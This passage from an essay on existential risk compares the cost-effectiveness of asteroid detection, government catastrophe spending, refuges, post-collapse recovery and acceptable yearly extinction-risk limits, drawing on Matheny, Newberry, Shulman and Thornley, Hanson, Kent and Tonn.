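Matheny's answer is a single fraction, so an error in any input changes the cost in proportion.

The most doubtful input is the assumption that a 10 km impact would kill everyone. AI Impacts thinks it probably would. Salotti, in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, instead treats an object 100 km across as the threat to the species, and puts the probability of such an impact at between 3 and 30 percent over the next billion years, or at most about one in 30 million per century. People also live in many more environments than most species do. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a disaster would have to reach virtually all of those environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce to cause extinction.

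Humanity's survival so far can't confirm Matheny's figure for the risk of extinction from asteroids, which works out at one in 100 million a year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to show that the yearly extinction risk from all natural causes combined is probably below one in 870,000. Matheny's figure is consistent with that limit, but so is a figure a hundred times larger or smaller.

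The 50 percent success rate is also a guess. AI Impacts reports that current technology may be unable to deflect objects large enough to cause extinction. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres across, but one 10 km across has roughly 250,000 times the volume.

Matheny's assumption of a constant population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years is a convenient simplification, and birth rates in many countries are already too low to sustain it. If the long-run average were 1 billion, the cost would rise tenfold. If people settled other planets, the cost could fall by a much larger factor.

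Finally, one in a million is a long-run average, and astronomers now have better evidence about the risk this century. They have tracked more than 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across, very probably including every one of 10 km or more, and none is on course to hit the Earth. The remaining risk from the largest asteroids is about one in 150 million per century.

| Change to Matheny's calculation | Cost per life-year |
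|---|---|
| None | $2.50 |
| Average population of 1 billion | $25 |
| 5 percent chance of success instead of 50 | $25 |
| 1 percent chance that a 10 km impact kills everyone | $250 |
| Impact risk of 1 in 150 million | $375 |
| The last three changes together | $375,000 |

The figure in the bottom row fails the American test even without discounting. It combines deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and much of the increase comes from the success of the asteroid surveys. Still, three reasonable changes are enough to eliminate the 40,000-to-one margin for error, which had looked enormous.

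### Newberry's recalculation

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, evaluated the real surveys, which had cost around $600 million since the 1990s, instead of Matheny's hypothetical system. Detecting an asteroid helps only if it is going to hit Earth and the warning helps people deflect it or survive the impact. Newberry therefore multiplied the chance of an impact in a century by the expected deaths and by a 5 percent chance that early detection would prevent them. Newberry used 5 percent as a placeholder because there is so little evidence.

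Newberry made the estimate under two assumptions. On the first, asteroids can cause a catastrophe but not extinction. An object between 1 and 10 km across has a 1 in 5,000 chance of arriving in an average century and would kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people:

$600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 0.05) = about $31,600 per life

On the second, an object of 10 km or more has a 1 percent chance of ending a future of 10^14 lives, all of them on Earth. The chance of such an impact is 1 in 1.5 million:

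$600 million ÷ (1/1.5 million × 10^12 × 0.05) = $18,000 per life

Matheny's $2.50 per life-year is about $200 for an 80-year life. The second figure is about 90 times higher, even though the real surveys cost far less than his imaginary system. Most of the difference comes from the 1 percent chance of extinction and the 5 percent chance of success.

Newberry compares these results with the roughly $9 million at which US agencies value a life, and the surveys look like an excellent bargain. But Newberry also puts the cost of saving a life through the best charities at $3,500, which makes the surveys five to nine times too expensive. The same telescopes provide both benefits, and counting them together lowers the cost to about $11,500 per life, still about three times what the charities need. Extinction prevention is more cost-effective than those charities only if far more future lives are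 at stake. If humanity spreads through the Solar System and 10^27 lives are at stake, each dollar spent on the surveys saved about 500 million of them.

Looking ahead, Newberry estimates that another $1.2 billion could deal with the asteroids that remain. For those between 1 and 10 km, the risk is now about 1 in 120,000 per century, and the cost comes to $75,000 per life. For the largest, it is just under $1,800. These two figures are too optimistic, because they leave out the 5 percent chance of success, and the second also leaves out the 1 percent chance of extinction. With those put back, the costs are about $1.5 million and $3.6 million. A government that values lives at $9 million should still pay, but a donor choosing between charities should not. (Comets pose a similar risk to the remaining asteroids of 1 km or more, and are harder to track because they spend most of their time far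 from the Sun.)

### Can the case do without future people?

Matheny's yardstick of $100,000 per life-year comes from what Americans pay to protect people who are already alive. His system can also be judged by its benefits only to people alive in 2007, of whom there were about 6.6 billion. If they had 40 years left on average, the system would save 132,000 expected life-years at about $150,000 each, or 3,300 lives at $6 million each. The cost per life-year is slightly above the yardstick, while the cost per life is slightly below $7 million, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on a life.

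The result is so close only because the analysis applies the American monetary value of a life to everyone in the world. If the United States paid the full cost and counted only its own citizens, each life saved would cost over $130 million. Boslough (2019) quotes a colleague's half-serious remark that 95 percent of NASA's spending on planetary defence is "foreign aid", because only 5 percent of the people it protects are American.

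In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show that much larger risks can justify spending on behalf of Americans alone. They consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years is then about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

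They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms agreements and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points:

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

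Discounting for ten years at 7 percent, the highest rate US regulators use, reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 percent of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth buying for their sake alone. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

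In the conservative version, valuing each life-year at $100,000 gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. If the package lowered the risk by 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1, the cost would exceed the benefit even with each life valued at $7 million. To defend the 0.1 figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the available evidence, and to judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems a modest claim, but it is a judgement without evidence comparable to the crater record.

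A package can also pass the test even if some of its parts would fail on their own. Suppose the better half of the $400 billion brings 70 percent of the benefit. The other half then returns $194 billion for $200 billion and isn't worth funding. Some variation of this kind is likely, because each measure against a danger leaves less risk for the others to remove. In Shulman and Thornley's own example, safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1 percent risk if used alone, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a percentage point.

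Smaller countries have a weaker case for acting alone. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a life at about £2 million. By the same method, the package would be worth only about $50 billion to Britain. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost, which would make even more expensive measures worthwhile, though such agreements are hard to reach.

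Their case for preventing pandemics is better supported, because it can draw on past events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumed that spending could remove at most half of such a risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The figure of over 8 percent given earlier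 is an average across simulations with varied assumptions. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of those simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't work.

### Worth buying, or worth putting first?

All of these results depend on the high price that rich countries put on their own citizens' lives. A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* objected to Jones that the best charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of $10 million. The objection also applies to Shulman and Thornley's package. Counting everyone in the world, a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million expected lives at $80,000 each. With their preferred 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each, about three times what the best charities need. The benefits to people alive today can justify a large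 government programme, but on these numbers they can't justify putting it ahead of global health. That would require either counting future people or the risk being easier to reduce than Shulman and Thornley suppose.

Shulman and Thornley do not think governments should count future generations as Matheny does, by including all of them in the benefit and then applying a standard that officials designed for ordinary health programmes. At $100,000 per life-year, his 8 billion expected life-years would be worth $800 trillion. A government that followed the rule consistently should therefore have been willing to spend more than ten times the world's yearly income to halve a one-in-a-million risk, which no electorate would accept. They add that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the possible reduction in risk, because the most effective measures already pass its test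 and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns.

However, people who care about future generations need not demand such sacrifices if they accept Parfit's limit on what any generation owes. Ord, who counts future people, proposed in *The precipice* that the world might eventually spend 1 percent of its income on protecting its future. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.13 percent of its GDP a year. The two proposals differ by a factor of about eight, which is within the normal range of political disagreement.

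The two approaches differ most over measures that do little for people now alive. The main example is refuges, which would save very few of the current population in a disaster. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to contribute for the sake of later generations.

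## Would a disaster that killed most people go on to kill everyone?

A refuge can save humanity only if a disaster leaves too few people alive outside it for humanity to survive. Hanson tried to estimate how often that might happen, starting from the sizes of past disasters.

### Why the largest disasters may cause most of the deaths

For many kinds of disaster, larger events become rarer according to a *power law*. The chance that an event's severity *S* exceeds some level *s* is:

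P(*S* > *s*) = *k* × *s*^(−*α*)

Here *k* reflects how common the disasters are overall, and the exponent *α* measures how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is 0.5, disasters at least 100 times as large are a tenth as common. Take 1,000 disasters that each kill at least 1,000 people:

| Deaths per disaster | Number of disasters | Average deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
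| 1,000 to 100,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 9 million |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 90 | 1 million | 90 million |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 9 | 100 million | 900 million |
| Over 1 billion | 1 | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion |

The disaster in the last row kills more people than the other 999 combined. If *α* were 2, disasters 100 times as large would be 10,000 times rarer, and about 99 percent of the deaths would fall in the first row. The dividing line is an *α* of 1, at which small and large disasters contribute equally to the total deaths.

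Hanson collected these exponents from earlier studies:

| Disaster | Measure of severity | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Windstorms | Energy | 12 |
| Tornadoes and terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.4 |
| Floods | Deaths | 1.35 |
| Earthquakes | Energy | 1 |
| Forest fires | Area | 0.66 |
| Hurricanes | Deaths | 0.58 |
| Wars and earthquakes | Deaths | 0.41 |
| Whooping cough and measles | Deaths | 0.26 |

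On these figures, anyone willing to spend money on preventing wars or plagues should spend most of it on preventing the very largest ones, even without counting future generations. Hanson noted that if only the number of deaths mattered, the disasters of most concern would be those that kill about half of humanity.

Earthquakes have an exponent of 1 by energy but only 0.41 by deaths, so the death toll seems to grow much faster than the shock. Hanson thought social collapse might be part of the reason. A modern society needs electricity, water, food and transport together, and a long failure of one can cause the others to fail. People also cooperate less when they may not live to benefit from a good reputation. A judge might take a bribe to stay alive, and once others expect this, they stop investing in anything that thieves could take. In Hanson's main illustration, only one in fifty people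 who survive the disaster also survive the collapse that follows. That ratio is a guess, and the earthquake figures have other possible explanations, such as buildings that withstand small tremors but fall down in large ones.

### Extending the curve to extinction

A power law has no upper limit, so at some point it gives more deaths than there are people. Hanson used the curve for wars to consider two ways of dealing with this.

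The first is a hard cutoff, where deaths follow the power law until they equal the world's population, and any stronger disaster kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10 percent a century.

The second is a soft cutoff, which allows for the fact that some people are harder to kill because they are healthier, better supplied or further away. If *T* is the total population and *D* the number who die:

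1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

In this model, a disaster just strong enough to kill everyone under the hard cutoff kills half the population, and one nine times as strong kills 90 percent. Reducing the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007 to 100 would take a disaster about 66 million times as strong as the first. Hanson put the chance of fewer than 100 survivors at 1 in 500,000 a year, or about 1 in 5,000 a century.

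The two estimates differ by a factor of 500, and data on past wars cannot show which is better, because the formulas give almost the same results for any war that kills a small part of humanity. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 analysis, uses data in which the worst year of conflict killed 0.63 percent of the world's population. Extinction would kill a share about 160 times as large. The analysis fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest years instead of assuming a power law. The answer in its subtitle is "not on priors", meaning that the record of past conflicts gives little reason to expect extinction from war.

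Hanson acknowledged that other curves might fit the data better, and treated the power law only as a reference case. For some disasters, the power law must stop holding well before extinction. Rocks break under too much pressure, which limits earthquakes to a magnitude of not much more than 9.6. The Chilean earthquake of 1960 was about that strong and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. For wars and plagues, the curve could also underestimate the risk, since it describes a past without engineered diseases and mostly without nuclear weapons.

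### A refuge for a hundred people

The choice of cutoff also determines whether refuges are worth building. Under the hard cutoff, a disaster leaves either many survivors or none, so prevention is the only protection. The case for refuges is strongest under the soft cutoff, the assumption that makes extinction least likely, because a disaster might leave humanity just below the number it needs to recover, and a refuge could make up the difference.

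Hanson assumed that humanity needs about 100 survivors living close together, because groups of around seventy people seem to have colonized both Polynesia and the Americas. If the survivors were scattered, many thousands might be needed. Halving the number required would prevent about a quarter of the extinctions on his curve. He suggested that stored sperm or other genetic technology might reduce the number from 1,000 to 10. On the same curve, this would make extinction about seven times rarer, although the 2007 draft of his chapter gives a factor of fifty.

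Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with a way to watch the surface and block the entrance. He proposed housing real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers there with their own tools, rather than filling the rooms with computers and textbooks, because a hundred people can't run an industrial economy and perhaps not even a farming one. The residents might perhaps rotate with others from a protected region to keep their skills fresh. Hanson expected the survivors' descendants to regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years. Matheny, who took up the idea, described it as a refuge "permanently housing as few as 100 people".

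Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, described a more elaborate refuge. About 150 people aged 18 to 40, chosen by lot like jurors, would live underground for a year at a time, and each new group would spend several weeks in quarantine. Jebari wanted the refuge occupied at all times because people who fled there during an epidemic might bring in a disease with a long incubation period. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms for decades. Unlike Hanson, Jebari would stock equipment for restarting industry, such as solar cells and small manufacturing plants, because survivors would find little easily extracted coal or oil.

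As a rough guide to cost, Jebari cited an American nuclear submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost $20 billion, the same as Matheny's asteroid system and far less than the $700 billion Jebari estimated for a Moon colony of 80 people. If the refuge lasted a century and halved the risk on Hanson's soft curve, it would prevent 200 times as much extinction risk as the asteroid system. That figure assumes that the refuge would be what saved humanity.

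### Which disasters would a refuge help with?

A refuge would help humanity recover from a disaster only if the disaster happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then do something for the recovery that nobody outside could do. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) examined which of the disasters discussed in earlier work would meet the last two conditions.

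| Kind of disaster | Examples | Would a refuge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, alien invasion | No, because the people inside would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, because plenty of people would survive outside |
| Lasting damage to the environment | Climate change, supernovae | Very little |
| Rapid death of everyone outside | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | Yes, but it is doubtful that either could do this |
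| Global food crisis | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Possibly |
| Collapse of society | Severe pandemic, world war | Possibly |

A *cobalt bomb* is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. Jebari thought it could make an area deadly for about 60 years. Beckstead found no public record that anyone had built one, and researchers in an early study had doubted that the fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everyone. To kill everyone, a pandemic would have to reach the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who already know how to live without industry. Submarine crews and people in existing bunkers would also have a better chance of surviving a disaster. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population, though with food for only a few months.

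A refuge could add little to the grain, livestock and fish left in a food crisis, but it might help by keeping some food from being shared. If crops failed for five years and the world's remaining food could feed everyone for only one, equal sharing would leave everyone to starve, while a hidden group with five years' supplies would survive. But an armed gang that seized a grain store could survive in the same way. In a social collapse, a refuge's advantage would be having food, tools and skilled people in one place.

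Jebari argued mainly that refuges also protect against disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead replied that unknown disasters would probably resemble the known ones, most of which are too large or too small for a refuge to matter. Neither could offer evidence about unknown disasters, but the burden of proof seems to fall on Jebari, since a refuge helps only within a narrow range of severity. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) were more hopeful, arguing in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many kinds of catastrophe if their design meets certain criteria.

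Beckstead guessed that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security would do more good, as would plans for producing food quickly after a disaster.

### Islands, and food without sunlight

A country can serve as a refuge if it is remote enough and can feed itself. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different places would cope with nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and widespread loss of electricity. They found nowhere that could withstand all of these. Australia did best, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The researchers compared countries partly by how often the documents mentioned them, and they warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking. The features that protect a country can also conflict. An island that closes its ports may keep out a plague, but it then has to manage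 without imported fuel and spare parts.

After a nuclear war or a huge eruption, smoke or other particles high in the atmosphere could block sunlight for years. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5°C, and estimates of the country's crop losses range from 8 to 61 percent across various modelled scenarios. Even the largest loss would leave more than a third of normal production, and nobody there would need to hide underground.

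Places that lost nearly all their crops would need other food. Factories such as paper mills and breweries could switch to making it, and some foods can be grown from biomass or fossil fuels. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) found that such foods could technically provide adequate diets, even for the people most at risk, if production expanded fast enough. It forecast mass starvation if no one prepared. Besides saving the species, these measures could save many more of the people now alive than a refuge for 150 people could.

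### Could the survivors stay alive?

Luisa Rodriguez made a detailed case on the EA Forum that a collapse would rarely lead directly to extinction. She considered three disasters:

- One kills half of humanity and leaves buildings and roads intact. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely.
- One kills 90 percent, destroys much infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. She thought extinction very unlikely.
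- One kills 99.99 percent, with worse damage, and leaves 800,000 people. She still thought extinction fairly unlikely.

She estimated that extinction became more likely than not only when the disaster itself left somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. Leftover food would give survivors a year or more to learn how to farm and fish, and more than a billion people are already subsistence farmers. Survivors would also live in separate groups, so a drought that killed one group would not usually kill the others.

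Rodriguez illustrated the last point with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be:

0.99^800 = about 1 in 3,000

With 80 groups of 100,000, the risk of extinction would be 45 percent, although it is hard to see why groups that large would fare so badly. The calculation assumes that the groups survive or die out independently. If there were a 5 percent chance of something that killed every group, such as a persistent disease in livestock and people, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 percent however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledged that correlated failures would raise the risk.

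She also described reasons for pessimism. Trained and well-equipped European explorers starved in the Arctic, Australia and Florida because they lacked the knowledge that let local people live comfortably nearby. She considered only whether people would die out within about a generation. But a group of a few hundred could last for centuries on a remote island before a storm or an epidemic wiped it out.

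### Could they rebuild?

Past populations usually recovered from setbacks. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates to identify 154 population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years. The median decline lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. Populations that had suffered frequent declines withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. These findings are encouraging, but only about a third of the declines exceeded 50 percent, and the populations were foragers, herders and farmers who lived without electricity. Today's societies also have little experience of recovering from a collapse.

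In a blog post, Jehn (2024) estimated that humanity would take about 5,000 years to industrialize again from hunting and gathering under good conditions, with a plausible range of 3,400 to 8,500 years. That total consists of about 2,000 years for the move to settled farming, 2,500 for the growth of complex pre-industrial states, and 500 for industrialization.

These figures come from societies that made each transition, so they don't show how many would fail. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues thought survivors would probably keep farming or regain it, since they would have modern crops and know that farming works. If they lost both the crops and that knowledge, they might need a stable, warm climate to develop farming again. Humans have had similar mental abilities for about 300,000 years, which included three warm periods between ice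 ages, but they developed farming only in the latest. If each warm period offers a one in three chance of developing farming, the chance of failing ten times in a row is under 2 percent. But ten warm periods would take about a million years, and the survivors would have to last that long.

The return of industry is more doubtful. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about whether the cause was cheap coal and expensive labour, a scientific culture, or some combination. China, India and Rome had advanced farming societies for centuries without industrializing. Earlier generations would also have used up the most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores, though survivors could build water wheels and wind turbines and take refined metal from ruined cities. Baum and his co-authors, including Hanson, tentatively judged a lost industrial economy about as likely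 to return as not, although Hanson had written in his own chapter that used-up resources would probably matter little.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the least favourable one, civilization exhausts its resources after 240 years and lies dormant for 100. It then recovers a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years before it collapses again. At that rate, it is active for only 38 percent of the millennium. Across the ten futures, how fast resources ran out and what proportion was recovered after a collapse made the most difference. But the researchers chose these values to suit each scenario instead of measuring them, and in their model every collapsed civilization eventually restarts, so the results can't show whether a real one would.

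### How recovery changes the priorities

If survivors would almost certainly rebuild, Parfit's ranking holds, and someone concerned with the long-term future should concentrate on the few dangers that could kill everyone, including those that no refuge could survive. The main exception is Alexandrie and Eden's case, in which the population always remains smaller than it would have been without the disaster.

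If recovery is doubtful, very large disasters become existential risks themselves. Suppose that a disaster that destroys industry everywhere is 50 times as likely as one that kills everyone outright:

- With a 1 percent chance that industry never returns, the larger class of disasters contributes half as many permanent losses as outright extinction.
- At 2 percent, the two contribute equally.
- At 50 percent, close to what Baum and his co-authors suggested, the disasters that leave survivors contribute 25 times as many.

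If humanity would be unlikely to recover from a collapse, extinction is less of a special case, because preventing nuclear war and ordinary famine would also protect the long-term future. How much less depends on whether remaining a farming society forever would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. People who think such a society would offer good lives will consider it a smaller loss, but those who expect most of the future's value to come from advanced technology will see little difference.

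For someone who discounts the future, even a recovery that is certain to happen may come too late to matter. At a pure time preference of only 0.1 percent a year, a 5,000-year collapse would be almost as bad as extinction.

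## What yearly risk of extinction would be acceptable?

On Hanson's two curves, the yearly chance that war ends humanity is about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500,000. Someone ranking good causes would compare the cost of lowering that chance with what the same money could do elsewhere. Some futures researchers and risk analysts asked instead for a level of risk that people should not exceed, even if they have other good uses for the money. Regulators already set such limits for aircraft and nuclear waste.

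### How yearly risks add up

The survival formula that Ng used for discounting also shows how small yearly risks add up. With a yearly risk of *r*:

chance of lasting *T* years = (1 − *r*)^*T*

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 10^434 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |

The top row uses the same yearly risk as the *Stern Review*. At that rate, humanity would probably die out within a thousand years and would have practically no chance of lasting as long as a typical species.

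The formula also gives the highest yearly risk that leaves a 99 percent chance of lasting *T* years, which is about 0.01 ÷ *T*. That is 1 in 100,000 for a thousand years, 1 in 100 million for a million years, and 1 in 100 billion for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable. Setting a limit this way requires choosing both the period and the acceptable chance of extinction within it.

### How small a risk, when everyone is at stake?

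In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) started from the number of people who would die. He complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. His main example was the Brookhaven collider, which Posner also discussed. The feared chain reaction would begin with a *killer strangelet*, a hypothetical speck of negatively charged matter that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei and keep growing.

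Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also had indirect evidence, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years and the Moon is still there. Two teams used astronomical evidence to put upper limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. The European team's main limit was 1 in 50 million. The other team's limits depended on its assumptions, and the most cautious was about 1 in 100,000. Kent multiplied both figures by the world's population:

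6 billion ÷ 50 million = 120 expected deaths

6 billion ÷ 100,000 = 60,000 expected deaths

He was sure that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. A European physicist who had led a safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. For any one person, after all, a risk of 1 in 50 million is about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But Kent pointed out that risk analysts normally count the loss of many lives as at least proportionally worse than the loss of one, and treat a gamble as at least as bad as its average result. By those two principles, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

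The European team had also written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit, the Earth would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long, according to the survival formula. The other team at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

These figures were upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. He asked only whether the limits were reassuring without the theoretical arguments.

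For a stricter test, he turned to British rules on nuclear waste. Operators of a disposal site had to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in 100,000, and to go on looking for improvements until it fell below 1 in a million. An accident of the kind these rules cover might kill about five people. An equally strict rule for a danger to everyone would be:

(5 ÷ 1 million) ÷ 6 billion = about 1 in 10^15 a year

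This counts only people now alive. Kent then assumed a population of 10 billion for another billion years, which makes 10^17 future lives, ten million times the present population. Counting them lowers the ceiling to 1 in 10^22 a year. He conceded that this step was controversial and would convince only those who think killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone. When Schubert and colleagues asked the public without further prompting, most disagreed with that view. Kent thought policy should follow the majority view, which on that evidence would favor the higher of his two ceilings.

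Kent's result also depends heavily on the comparison with nuclear waste. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and if society's tolerance of those deaths were the standard, the same arithmetic would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 7,000. Nuclear waste is the better comparison for a physics experiment because people who live near a waste site, like the billions who have never heard of a collider, get little in return for the risk, whereas drivers get to travel. However, the rules Kent used apply to each site separately, so a country with many sites accepts a larger total risk.

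### Looser limits

Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly accepted far more risk. Before the first test, scientists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A magazine quoted him in a 1959 interview as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

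Kent found no such calculation in the scientists' report, which argued that a runaway reaction was physically unreasonable but gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Kent still took the number as evidence of the risk Compton considered acceptable in wartime.

Physicists at Brookhaven and the European laboratory CERN discussed another standard, the *asteroid test*, which allows an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at around 1 in a billion a year, but he objected to the reasoning. Everyone now alive will die within about 120 years anyway, he argued, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. He added that asteroids are a poor example of a danger people have to accept, since it may be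 possible to deflect them.

The asteroid test has a further weakness if people apply it to one activity at a time. A thousand activities that each just pass would together carry a 1 in a million risk of extinction a year, which would give humanity only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

### Tonn's three obligations

Kent borrowed his standard from existing safety rules, whereas Tonn started from what the present generation owes to later ones. His 2009 paper uses three criteria:

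- The *Fairness Criterion* concerns fair treatment of later generations.
- The *Unfinished Business Criterion* concerns what humanity has begun and not yet completed.
- The *Maintaining Options Criterion* concerns the choices that remain open to later generations. Extinction would remove all of them.

Tonn derived a numerical limit from each criterion, and all of them came out at or below 10^-20, or 1 in 100 billion billion.

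The idea of unfinished business goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops it with examples of how recently much of human progress began. The abolition of legally fixed social hierarchies started barely 200 years ago, and relativity and quantum mechanics are about a century old. If humanity died out now, such work would be left incomplete, and Knutzen treats this as a different loss from the happiness future people would have had. Someone can therefore care about unfinished business without accepting the total view.

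But wanting to see the work finished does not by itself require a yearly risk as low as 10^-20. If the work took another 10,000 years, a yearly risk of 1 in a million would give humanity a 99 percent chance of completing it. Even limiting the chance of failure to one in a million over the Earth's remaining billion years would allow a yearly risk of 1 in 10^15. Justifying a limit of 10^-20 requires a longer period, a much smaller tolerance for failure, or a step like Kent's that multiplies the harm by the number of lives.

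| Basis of the limit | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the bomb test | 3 in 1 million, once |
| Asteroid test | About 1 in 1 billion a year |
| Kent, less than one expected death | 1 in 6 billion for the whole experiment |
| Kent, nuclear waste rules | 1 in 10^15 a year |
| Tonn, obligations to later generations | 1 in 10^20 |
| Kent, nuclear waste rules with future lives | 1 in 10^22 a year |

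(Kent thought the risk should be well below each of his figures.)

Estimates of the actual risk at the time were far higher. Bostrom cites an informal 2008 poll of experts in which the median estimate was a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 440 a year, or more than 10^17 times Tonn's limit. With a gap that wide, it hardly matters whether his limit applies to a year or a century. Even now that astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids, the remaining risk from asteroids alone is several billion times his limit.

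Tonn's companion paper, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, surprisingly concludes that people do meet the standard for human extinction, though "by chance, not by design". That could be true only if the standard were much looser than 10^-20 or nearly every published estimate of the risk were far too high. By 2014, Tonn and Dorian Stiefel were writing that many people agree the risk is high and intolerable.

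### Could anyone tell whether humanity meets the limit?

No one can confirm from experience that the yearly risk is as low as 10^-20. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also estimated the natural risk of extinction from the survival of *Homo sapiens* alone, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. By the survival formula, a species facing a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 has only a 10 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 it has less than one chance in a million. To rule out a yearly risk above 10^-20 with the same confidence, researchers would need a record more than ten billion times as long as the age of the universe.

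A theoretical argument can rule out smaller risks than experience can, but it may contain a mistake. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. By that standard, a physicist would need extraordinary confidence in a safety proof before using it to show that a risk is below 1 in 10^15.

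The evidence on most other dangers is much weaker. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, found that none of the published claims of a high extinction risk used a rigorous method suited to the problem. They compared several ways to improve the estimates, from asking experts to building networks of linked probabilities.

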